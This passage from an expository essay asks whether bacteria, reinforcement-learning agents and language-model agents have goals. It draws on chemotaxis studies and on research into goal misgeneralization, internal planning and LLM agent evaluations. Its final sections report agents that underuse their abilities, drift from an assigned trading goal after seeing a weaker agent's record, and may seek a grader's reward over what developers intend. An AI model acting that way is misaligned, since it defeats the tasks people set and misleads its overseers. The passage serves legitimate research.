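A similar dispute concerns the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii*. An earlier study calculated that its accuracy was within a factor of about 6 of the physical limit, assuming that an ideal cell starts a fresh estimate every 0.1 seconds. Mattingly and colleagues think an ideal cell could keep averaging for 0.45 seconds, which is how long this bacterium tends to keep its direction. The limit depends on the cube of that time, so the new assumption raises it about 90-fold and makes the bacterium look that much worse, without any new observations of it.

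Endres's (2026) commentary on the hundredfold gap, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, suggests that cells "may not need more" information. Endres cites Berg and Purcell's finding that a cell can come fairly close to the physical limit with receptors covering only 1 percent of its surface. In another model fitted to experiments, performance varied by only a few percent over a wide range of noise levels. These results suggest that chemotaxis tolerates noise, but better information may still help, since the simulated ideal cells climbed several times faster.

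Endres also mentions an argument by Celani and Vergassola that the bacterium's strategy secures the highest minimum intake of attractant, whatever the surrounding concentrations. That is a different goal from climbing one gradient quickly, and a cell could pursue it well while climbing slowly. Noise might even help with some goals, such as exploring when food is patchy, because it can make a few runs very long.

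The same cell reaches 66 percent of the best speed if the observer treats both its swimming habits and the information in its kinase activity as fixed, 35 percent if it could have had better habits, and about 12 percent if it could have had a noiseless interior. These figures don't contradict each other, because each assumes different limits on the cell. The claim "*E. coli* acts rationally for its goal" is incomplete until the speaker adds which limits the cell can't help having, just as "the runner is fast" is incomplete until we know the runner's age.

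An observer isn't entirely free to choose the limits, though. Mattingly and colleagues list several possible reasons for the noise: the cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations, it packs receptors for different chemicals into one cluster, and a better sensor might use too much energy. They also propose checking whether any cell in a genetically identical population comes close to the physical limit. If even one did, the biochemistry would evidently allow it, and the others would be falling short because of energy demands or competing tasks. An observer who says the noise is unavoidable could therefore turn out to be wrong.

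Even after the test, observers could describe the cell's goal differently. If good sensing is possible but uses a lot of energy, one observer can say that the cell wants to climb the gradient and has limited energy. Another can say that it wants both to climb and to save energy. They would predict the same behavior in every condition where the energy limit and the preference for saving energy have the same effect.

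Both papers also assume the goal. Mattingly and colleagues measure performance by how fast cells climb a gradient because they consider climbing gradients to be the goal of chemotaxis. The cells with reversed receptors, which swim away from MeAsp, would score below zero on this measure, however efficiently they used what they sensed. High efficiency for a goal is some evidence that a system is organized around it, but researchers have to specify the goal before they can calculate the efficiency.

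### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgment about agency depends on choices like these. The paper starts from four conditions that philosophers have proposed for agency. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust its behavior to serve that goal. The paper argues that the observer has to make a choice about each condition before checking whether the system meets it. Together these choices make up a frame of reference.

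The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick illustrates the first condition, since we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether *E. coli*'s motors belong to the cell is a similar question, and the answer affected whether an observer could describe the cell as rational. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it seems not to meet the condition about the source of action, since the energy came from the ball. But Abel and colleagues point out that formal tests for this condition depend on which variables the observer puts in the causal model, as the example of the thermometer and its blueprint also showed.

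They consider the third condition the most important. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behavior, because no other behavior would have scored higher. Some further principle has to exclude such goals. The fourth condition is just as flexible. If a fixed rule produces different outputs for different inputs, one observer can say the system adapts and another can say it never changes.

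Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that each judgment requires a choice, but it doesn't follow that the choices are arbitrary, as they also claim. They offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. About the source of action and adjustment, they claim that some or many systems count as agents in one frame and not in another. The answer for other systems could still be the same in every reasonable frame.

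Physics, where the term comes from, also doesn't treat everything as relative. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, but two trains that collide do so in every frame. Similarly, the bacteria lengthened their runs in the glutamate experiment, and a marble can't be tricked in the same way, whatever boundary or limits we choose.

### Goals that differ only in the details

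Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by considering how goal-directedness is measured. They argue that a score for goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples replaces a mouse looking for cheese with a stone. The stone can't move, so the best it can do is no different from random behavior. MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle the stone, because a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect.

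Rajcic and Søgaard think a black hole is a harder case. Whichever way the mouse goes, it ends up inside. They say that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we model its choices, since different moves could lead to different states that are equally valuable. But as in the maze without cheese, every choice leads to the same utility, so MEG is zero however many states the model contains. The score would change only if the observer also cared about something else, such as how soon the mouse arrived.

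Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about fine-grained goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to cheese might want that particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. If we describe a goal as a list of conditions, we can always add one more, and it is hard to say in general how to distinguish the longer list from the shorter one. Rajcic and Søgaard think researchers who look inside a system for its goals face the same problem.

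For *E. coli*, the goals might be "reach aspartate" and "reach aspartate in water below 40 degrees". If every observation was made in cooler water, the two goals give the same utilities and therefore the same MEG. An experimenter can tell the goals apart by warming the water to 40 degrees or more, but there will always be another condition that nobody has tested.

This problem doesn't seem to be specific to goals. All the evidence so far also fits the claim that aspartate binds to the receptor only until the year 2100. Biologists reject that claim because it adds a complication that explains nothing, and they can reject extra conditions on a goal for the same reason. If two goals would lead to different behavior, an experiment can at least count against one of them. Choosing between goals that no possible experiment could distinguish doesn't change what anyone should expect the cell to do.

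### Real patterns

Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) responds to the idea that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation. It proposes that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing them point by point, even if that description is imperfect or nobody has found it.

Listing the colors of 10,000 black and white dots on a page one by one takes 10,000 bits. If the dots form regular stripes but 1 percent of them have the wrong color, describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes a little over 800 bits. An observer who hasn't noticed the stripes is missing something about the page.

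The same reasoning applies to the imaginary cell in the worked example for MEG. Taking its heading into account, instead of assuming a constant tumble rate, improved the predictions by 0.0022 nats (about 0.0032 bits) per step. If writing down a second tumble probability takes 10 extra bits, the longer description makes up for them after about 3,100 steps. An observer whose notation needs 20 extra bits reaches the same conclusion after about 6,200 steps. So it is a fact that the cell responds to its heading, even though the exact amount saved depends on the notation.

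The choice of language matters more when two descriptions make the same predictions. In that example, the goal of heading up while also preferring to run predicted the same tumbles as the list of two probabilities, so more data will never favor either one. They differ only in length, and which is shorter can depend on the language. An observer may choose the goal if their language has a convenient word for "prefers", or the list if they usually work with tables of probabilities.

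Dennett accepted this consequence. Two people can follow different patterns in the same data, each tolerating different errors, and both can predict successfully without any deeper fact making one of them wrong. So two informed observers can both be justified in describing the same cell differently. But once they agree on a language, a set of possible goals and the limits on the cell, neither can choose how much assuming a goal improves the predictions. The 66 percent is objective in the same sense, because anyone who repeats the measurements with the same assumptions should get about the same figure.

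Someone who holds the representational view may object that a goal description could be very useful for predicting a system that contains no representation of a goal, so its usefulness doesn't show that the system has a goal. Whether either of the two mail robots has a map with the office marked on it doesn't depend on how anyone prefers to describe its route. But philosophers disagree about what counts as a representation in the case of molecules in a cell, so this view also requires choosing a standard.

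### Deriving a goal from the equations

In the interview on AXRP, Wentworth wanted a way to get from the equations for *E. coli* to the goals and world model that biologists attribute to it. The same method should work for financial markets and neural networks, which people also describe as having goals. (Wentworth's sketch of the mechanism has phosphate groups on the receptor where the cell uses methyl groups, but the proposal doesn't depend on this.)

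Current work mostly starts by assuming a goal. Mattingly and colleagues assume that the cell's goal is to climb the gradient, then calculate how well it does so. Nakamura and Kobayashi also start with a goal, and derive equations that resemble the cell's. A derivation of the kind Wentworth wants would start with the equations for receptors, methylation and motors, without assuming that the cell is looking for anything. It would have to produce a goal, along with whatever beliefs and limits are needed to turn that goal into behavior. It should then correctly predict the result of an experiment not used in the derivation, such as one in which running lowers the concentration and tumbling raises it. The same method should yield no goal for a marble in honey.

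It would also need a principled way to choose among goals that fit equally well, because otherwise it could always return the utility function that is zero everywhere. Abel and colleagues call this choice arbitrary. Following Dennett, they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as the principle, but they leave comparing it with the alternatives to future research.

Wentworth warns against assuming that the result has to be a utility function. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later hold 150 of each. How many Google shares they will then accept for one Apple share can depend on the trades they made along the way, because those trades determined whether the traders who like Apple or the ones who like Google became richer. No utility function over the market's total holdings can represent this, even though nobody can make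 a guaranteed profit from the market. The behavior of *E. coli* also depends on its past, but in a simpler way. Its response to warmth can reverse after it has adapted to plenty of attractant, so a fixed preference for certain temperatures would describe it badly.

Wentworth compares the task to that of Newton, who had to define force, mass and acceleration together. The simple relation between them showed that the definitions were right. By this standard, defining a goal on its own isn't enough. The speed limit in the 2021 paper by Mattingly and colleagues is a modest example of such a relation, since it connects what a cell learns to how well it can do. It holds for a broad class of cells that run and tumble in shallow gradients, but only for the goal of climbing.

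Wentworth is optimistic because people's intuitions about agents must come from somewhere, and argues that whatever we can understand intuitively we can also understand mathematically. But biologists' intuitions about *E. coli* may come from its dynamics and also from knowing that the cell eats and that its ancestors survived by finding food. The equations for its response to MeAsp would be the same whether or not the cell could digest it. We might therefore be able to derive from the signaling pathway alone that the cell is trying to reach MeAsp, but we couldn't derive that it is looking for food.

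## Reinforcement-learning agents: telling a learned goal from a learned cue

Nobody knows for certain which benefits led natural selection to shape how *E. coli* swims, but programmers know what reward they used to train a reinforcement-learning program because they chose it. Knowing the reward may still not settle what goal the program has.

In other ways, a small trained agent resembles the bacterium. An outside process shaped its policy, usually gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs). The weights usually stay fixed after training, so the agent generally passes the counterfactual view's test only if its training counts as part of the system. The agent responds to cues, and may do so without representing whatever earned the reward.

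Researchers can examine a reinforcement-learning agent far more thoroughly than a cell. They can read and change any number inside it, then rerun the same situation to see what difference the change makes.

### Agents trained to find a source

Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025), in *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis*, trained simulated swimmers modeled on *E. coli*. Each swimmer alternated between running and drifting, and took a new random direction whenever it switched. It earned a reward only for finding a round target, which it could detect only while drifting. One group sensed their distance from the target, as a stand-in for attractant concentration. After a million attempts, about 20 percent found the target within the time limit, up from 0.6 percent at the start. Another group could also sense whether they had just moved closer, and about 94 percent succeeded after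 half as many attempts.

The learned policy is a table that gives the probability of switching in every situation, so anyone can read it. Swimmers that could sense their progress ran longer before switching when they were getting closer than when they weren't, much as *E. coli* does. *Emergence of Chemotactic Strategies with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that reinforcement learning often produces this kind of movement.

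On the behavioral view, the more successful group has the goal of reaching the target, since its success rate falls only slowly as the starting distance grows. On the representational view it has no such goal, because the table lists only what to do in each situation, like the mail robot's table of turns. The swimmers do learn to stop running once inside the target, which *E. coli* doesn't do at a source, but that takes only one more entry in the table.

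In *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning*, Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2025) simulated an agent that never stops learning as it moves along a line, and that tends to be found near peaks of attractant. It stores what it learns in four numbers, one for each combination of a high or low concentration with carrying on or turning back. Although these numbers keep changing, the agent fails the counterfactual test, because the learning signal that updates them depends on whether the concentration rose or fell just before the agent acted, not on what the action led to. If someone held the agent in place and varied the concentration around it, the numbers would still change, as methylation does in a cell stuck to glass.

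Following a smell through moving air is harder, because turbulence breaks the odor into scattered patches. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (*Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, 2023) trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, to find the source of a simulated odor. The agents moved rather like flying insects, heading toward the source while they kept meeting the odor and making wide sideways or circling movements after losing it.

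Singh and colleagues then looked for useful quantities in the activity of one network's 64 units. They found the direction the agent was facing, the time since it had last met the odor, and running averages of what it had recently smelled. They report no encoding of the source's position, but this is only weak evidence that there isn't one, since a quantity can go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Still, the task may not require one. The agents in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026) have a single internal state, the time since they last detected the odor, which can't encode a place.

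Agents that keep a map of where the odor source might be have an advantage at long range. *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence* compares them with agents that have no map and respond to odor alone, which have to start in or near the odor. An agent with a map can search from much farther away because it can also learn from smelling nothing, which makes some source locations less likely. Behavior alone can therefore hint at whether an agent has a map, provided the test starts far enough from the source.

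### The coin at the end of the level

In these tasks, the cue leads to the target, so an experimenter has to separate the two to find out which one an agent pursues. Adler did this with chemicals that attracted *E. coli* but didn't feed it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Training lasted 200 million time steps and used 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end and earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned a reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization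 when an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than what earned it reward in training.

An agent that often gets the coin isn't necessarily trying to, because an agent that ignores the coin can still run into it on its way through a level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The difference of 3.6 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

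*E. coli* swims toward MeAsp, which isn't food, but not toward glycerol, which is. Moving the coin away from the end of the level tests an agent for both kinds of behavior at once, by showing whether it still goes to the end when the reward isn't there and whether it ignores the reward in its new location.

We can know what an agent was rewarded for and still not know its goal, just as a complete evolutionary record would not settle the goal of Dretske's magnetic bacteria. In every successful training attempt, the agent both went right and reached the coin. Someone who follows Millikan can say that the purpose of the agent's movement is to reach the coin, because that earned the reward. But if the goal depends on what the agent responds to, then its goal is to go right, and it achieves this goal very well. Calling the behavior "misgeneralization" means judging it by the goal the designers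 intended.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent could have learned either to go right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got that far. However, a separate part of the system, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. A visible coin made no clear difference to these estimates. The training method uses them to improve the policy, but the agent doesn't use them to choose its moves. Anyone who took them for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall. This is why the representational view requires a goal to guide the choice of actions, not merely to exist somewhere in the system.

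An agent can also keep pursuing something that was only a means to reward. In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

On the intentional-stance view, the CoinRun agent probably has the goal of going right, for the same reason that AlphaGo's network counts as an agent. Langosco and colleagues built Orseau and colleagues' comparison of goals and devices into their definition and tested it on paths through a grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, but only 0.07 for a path that was random until it met a memorized route. However, scripts generated these paths, not trained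 networks. The device descriptions were also more limited, since they could use only the type of square ahead, while the goal descriptions could use the position in the grid.

Changing the training changes what the agent pursues. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to pursue coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of it. The agent together with its training therefore meets the counterfactual criterion, as an *E. coli* lineage does, because training produces a different policy when going right no longer guarantees the reward.

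*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions can fail to have this effect. If the coin is somewhere else in one level in a thousand, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most a thousandth, so a policy can pursue the wrong goal and still come very close to the best average, even though it loses all the reward in that one level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximizes the average reward, but not training that approximately minimizes the largest shortfall from the best possible reward. In small grid worlds, existing methods designed to minimize that shortfall were more robust to misgeneralization, though they didn't always reach the minimum.

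### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

It is hard to predict which of two cues an agent will follow when cues that appeared together in training are separated. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in color but not in shape, 89 percent of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied many more agents and found that shape usually mattered more than color.

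They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach either one object or two different objects in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and counted which one it reached first. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

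MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues tested in CliffWorld, models a choice between two options in the same way. The scores, derived from three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.7 percent of the time. The training did not reward this consistency.

This is good evidence for goals on the intentional-stance view, because 24 scores summarize an agent's choices among 276 pairs. But it doesn't distinguish goals from cues, since a bacterium could rank attractants just as consistently because of the proportions of its receptors.

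An agent's ranking also depends on its training history. Brown and Young found that agents trained on one object and then another were still attracted to features of the first, even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. An observer who knew only the most recent reward would therefore often mispredict what an agent would pursue.

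### Editing the position of the cheese

Sometimes reading a policy is enough to predict how it will fail. A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a decision-tree policy, which is a series of simple questions about the input. During training, the goal and a pool of lava were always in the same places. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve only that layout, and tests confirmed that it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The study calls this goal misgeneralization. By the definition of Langosco and colleagues, though, an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill rather than changed its goal, much like the mail robot that keeps turning toward a closed corridor.

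Nobody can read a network with millions of weights this way. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese that was always in the top right part of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, it reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. Three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy which way it would go.

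About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of numbers, each laid out like a small map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids with high values where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these grids with values from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

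They could also redirect the network in mazes without cheese. When they raised a single number, out of 32,768, at a chosen place in one grid, the network often went toward that place. They measured success by the average probability of each correct step along the shortest path, which was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the network would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3 percent of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6 percent. Moving real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

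*E. coli* has no stored location that an experimenter could overwrite like this. Mini and colleagues conclude that they found representations of a goal, but the grids might only register where the cheese appears to be. In that case, editing them would be like holding the match under the thermostat's sensor.

Another of their experiments favors this more modest reading. They measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference while the cheese was present. In most of the mazes they examined, the network then behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference instead of subtracting it didn't make the network pursue the cheese more, though one might expect it to if the difference encoded how strongly the cheese attracts the network.

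The grids could both mark the cheese's position and direct the network toward it, like the signals Spurrett calls "pushmi-pullyu". If an edit made the network avoid the cheese while the grids still marked its position, the grids would be a record of where the cheese is, and whatever the edit changed would be a better candidate for the goal. Until someone finds such an edit, the maze network only partly meets the representational criterion. An internal state stands for a place and guides movement toward it, but it may not represent that place as something to reach.

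### Planning without a built-in planner

The puzzle game Sokoban requires more foresight than a maze. A player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game without a built-in planner or model of its rules. They say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

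They looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one specific thing from a network's activity. For every square on the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did much better than probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced a route that was blocked. When the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate.

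To test whether these plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the way to start. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random probes. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Box goes the long way | Same, random edit |
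|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some groups of units store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The connections between these units encode how each push changes the box's position, and they extend a path forward from the box and backward from the target. An obstacle produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

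This is the clearest case so far of what Hubinger and colleagues mean by internal search. On the representational view, the case for a goal is therefore stronger in the Sokoban network than in the bacterium. But the edits changed only the network's route, and a trial counted as a success only if the boxes still ended up on the targets. Edits to the maze network changed its destination, but nobody showed that it plans. The most convincing result would be an edit that made the Sokoban network treat an ordinary square as a target and plan a new route to it.

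Even that wouldn't show exactly what the plans are for. In ordinary levels, the targets are the squares with a certain marking, so the network might be planning to get boxes onto targets, or it might be pursuing a cue by planning to get them onto marked squares.

### Can a classifier recognize a goal?

Taking networks apart one at a time is slow. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train classifiers that recognize goal-directed policies in general. For this they needed examples with labels, so they produced policies by different methods. Some policies were random. Others were nearly optimal for rewards scattered at random over all situations, or for rewards in only a few situations, which should require looking further ahead. They define a policy's goal-directedness as

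G = p / (1 − p)

where *p* is the probability, according to the classifier, that the policy came from the more goal-directed of two methods. If *p* is 0.9, G is 9.

Xu and Rivera tested classifiers in small artificial environments with ten situations and four actions. The classifiers used either the policies themselves or features chosen by hand, and the best clue was whether a policy stayed where it was, which random policies did more often. The classifiers used a network's activity only in a test on a language model, where their accuracy was over 70 percent.

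Under Xu and Rivera's definition, which follows the intentional stance, a policy is goal-directed if pursuing some reward is a good description of it. But their labels record how each policy was produced. They acknowledge that this presupposes that optimizing for a reward produces goal-directed policies, which is part of what the classifier is supposed to find out. A perfect classifier trained on these labels would identify how a policy was produced. Applied to *E. coli*, it might show that the policy was selected for its results, which biologists already know.

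The classifiers also failed a test with a simulated taxi. Xu and Rivera took policies trained to deliver passengers, each specifying an action for 500 situations, and changed 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The ratings also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera replaced every action but kept the taxi moving or standing still in the same situations as before. The classifiers had apparently learned to detect how often a taxi stands still, which correlated with the correct label in their training examples.

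## Language-model agents: what each test can and cannot detect

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Developers make it an agent by running some of its output as commands, which might move a piece through a maze, edit a file or sell shares. The CoinRun and Sokoban networks each had one task, but a language-model agent can get a new task in every prompt, the text it receives before it responds.

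Making *E. coli* swim away from MeAsp took two extra amino acids in a receptor, but one sentence of input may be enough to make a language-model agent avoid a square in a maze, with no change to its weights. The agent's behavior can also change within a conversation, because each output depends on all the text so far, including its own earlier moves and their results.

Text also makes it too easy to attribute goals. A model that always gives the same response to the same text follows a deterministic policy, and McGregor and colleagues proved that every such policy is the single best one for some goal. An observer could always say that the model wanted to produce the exact words it produced. A useful test has to specify an outcome beyond the words, such as where a piece ends up in a maze.

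An observer can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming it has one of a few likely goals, such as feeding or fleeing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody has such a list of goals for language models. If a model only makes statements and two of them contradict each other, it is also unclear which one to treat as its belief. Agents provide more evidence because an observer can compare what they wrote about a file with what they did to it.

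### Whether an agent uses what it can do

An agent may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to separate these causes with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one task, a model must build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent. If it measured each block once, it would put a 10-centimeter block and a 9-centimeter block in the right order about 77 percent of the time, rising to 99 percent with nine measurements each.

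The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded the model's errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors but always uses the two blocks it judges to be tallest. With five blocks, choosing at random gives towers that average 15 centimeters, and choosing perfectly gives about 17.5. If the simulated builder would reach 17 centimeters and the model builds 16.5, the model scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75, losing points only for the half centimeter it could have gained with the measuring skill it had.

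All eight models tested, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Most models did not fully use their abilities, though chance could explain the small shortfalls of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding "really go for it" to the prompt helped Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat but did not close the gap.

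The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. But the models ranked in roughly the same order across four block-building tasks, and that order mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that the score measures something stable about a model.

A low score doesn't mean that a model lacks goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that measures each block once might be pursuing those goals very well. Persistence doesn't always indicate a goal either. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, and someone who only counted measurements would have mistaken this for determination.

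### A map that the agent may not use

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behavior and the activations of one agent. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes.

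The agent chose the best available move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent of the time on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. On the behavioral view, this is good evidence that the agent was heading for the goal square rather than, say, a particular corner.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the agent's activations what was in each square. Using activations from just before the agent began its written reasoning, the probe was correct for roughly 70 percent of squares. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe was correct for only 39 percent of squares on grids where the first probe reached 76 percent. So the activations seem to contain a rough map of the grid,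 though not in a form that a linear probe can read as well.

Such a map could help with a problem in any behavioral test. If an agent walks into a dead end, it may have been going somewhere else or been wrong about where the wall was. Dennett would attribute a false belief to it, but an observer who can attribute any belief can excuse any mistake. Arghal and colleagues instead decoded the agent's beliefs from its activations. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

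That figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right. Comparing the decoded map with equally inaccurate maps from other runs would show how many. At every grid size, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map, so the agent was probably using information that the probe missed.

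Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the agent's first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5 percent afterward. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses. Accuracy in reading the map fell from 75 percent before the reasoning to 60 percent afterward, perhaps because the agent no longer needs much of the map once it has settled on a move.

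The evidence that the agent uses this map is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the places in the text where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the agent reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. That change is little evidence that the agent uses the map in particular, because replacing everything it has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid.

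The Sokoban network came closer to meeting the representational view's condition because editing its plans changed its route. With language models, experimenters can also edit the written reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses both kinds of edit in a grid world to test what affects an agent's actions.

### Changing what the actions do

*E. coli* apparently fails the counterfactual test because a cell can't learn that running has started to lower the concentration. In some of the mazes that Arghal and colleagues built, the language-model agent needed a key to get through a locked door to the goal, and it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent picked up the key in only 17 percent of runs, so it mostly adjusted its behavior to whether the key was useful.

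The useless key still had some influence on the agent. Of the agent's suboptimal moves, 75 percent were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, that association was competing with the goal in the prompt.

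This is a fairly easy version of the test. The agent could see whether there was a door, so an agent following a fixed rule to fetch keys only when there are doors would pass. An experimenter could make the test harder by secretly swapping the commands "up" and "down". If the experimenter announced the swap, the agent could pass by treating the announcement as an instruction to type the other word.

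If the swap isn't announced, the agent has to detect it by comparing its past commands with their results, which are both in the conversation. Suppose a fifth of commands move the piece in a direction chosen at random from the four. The piece is then 17 times as likely to go down after the command "up" if the commands are swapped (0.85 against 0.05). Even an agent that was initially 99 percent sure that the commands were normal should favor a swap after seeing this twice. The bacterium could never draw this conclusion, because it keeps no record of whether it was running or tumbling.

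One can object that the agent, like the mouse that learns where the cheese is, only ever follows a single fixed rule. The answer again depends on whether it keeps adjusting when its actions achieve nothing, as methylation does in a cell stuck to glass. A grid that ignores the language-model agent's commands and moves the piece at random would test this. Once the agent has had a chance to discover that its commands have no effect, moving the goal square should no longer change what it types. An agent that kept typing moves toward the goal would fail this part of the test, and might only be completing the kind of text it was asked for.

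An agent that passes is responding to what its actions achieve, which *E. coli* doesn't do. But it may be doing so only to reach the goal in the prompt. If the prompt had named a different square, an agent with the same weights would have adjusted its actions just as well to reach that one.

A conversation can also change the goal itself. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), language-model agents had to maximize a hedge fund's profits in a trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to this goal when the experimenters pressured them to abandon it. But they often drifted from it when the conversation began with the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. When an agent changes its behavior, an observer therefore has to check whether the new behavior still serves the original goal.

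### The grader or the developers

To find a goal that comes from training, an experimenter has to look beyond what the prompt asks for. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, using an automated grader to score the outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to get a high score behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two goals by changing what a model believes about its grader.

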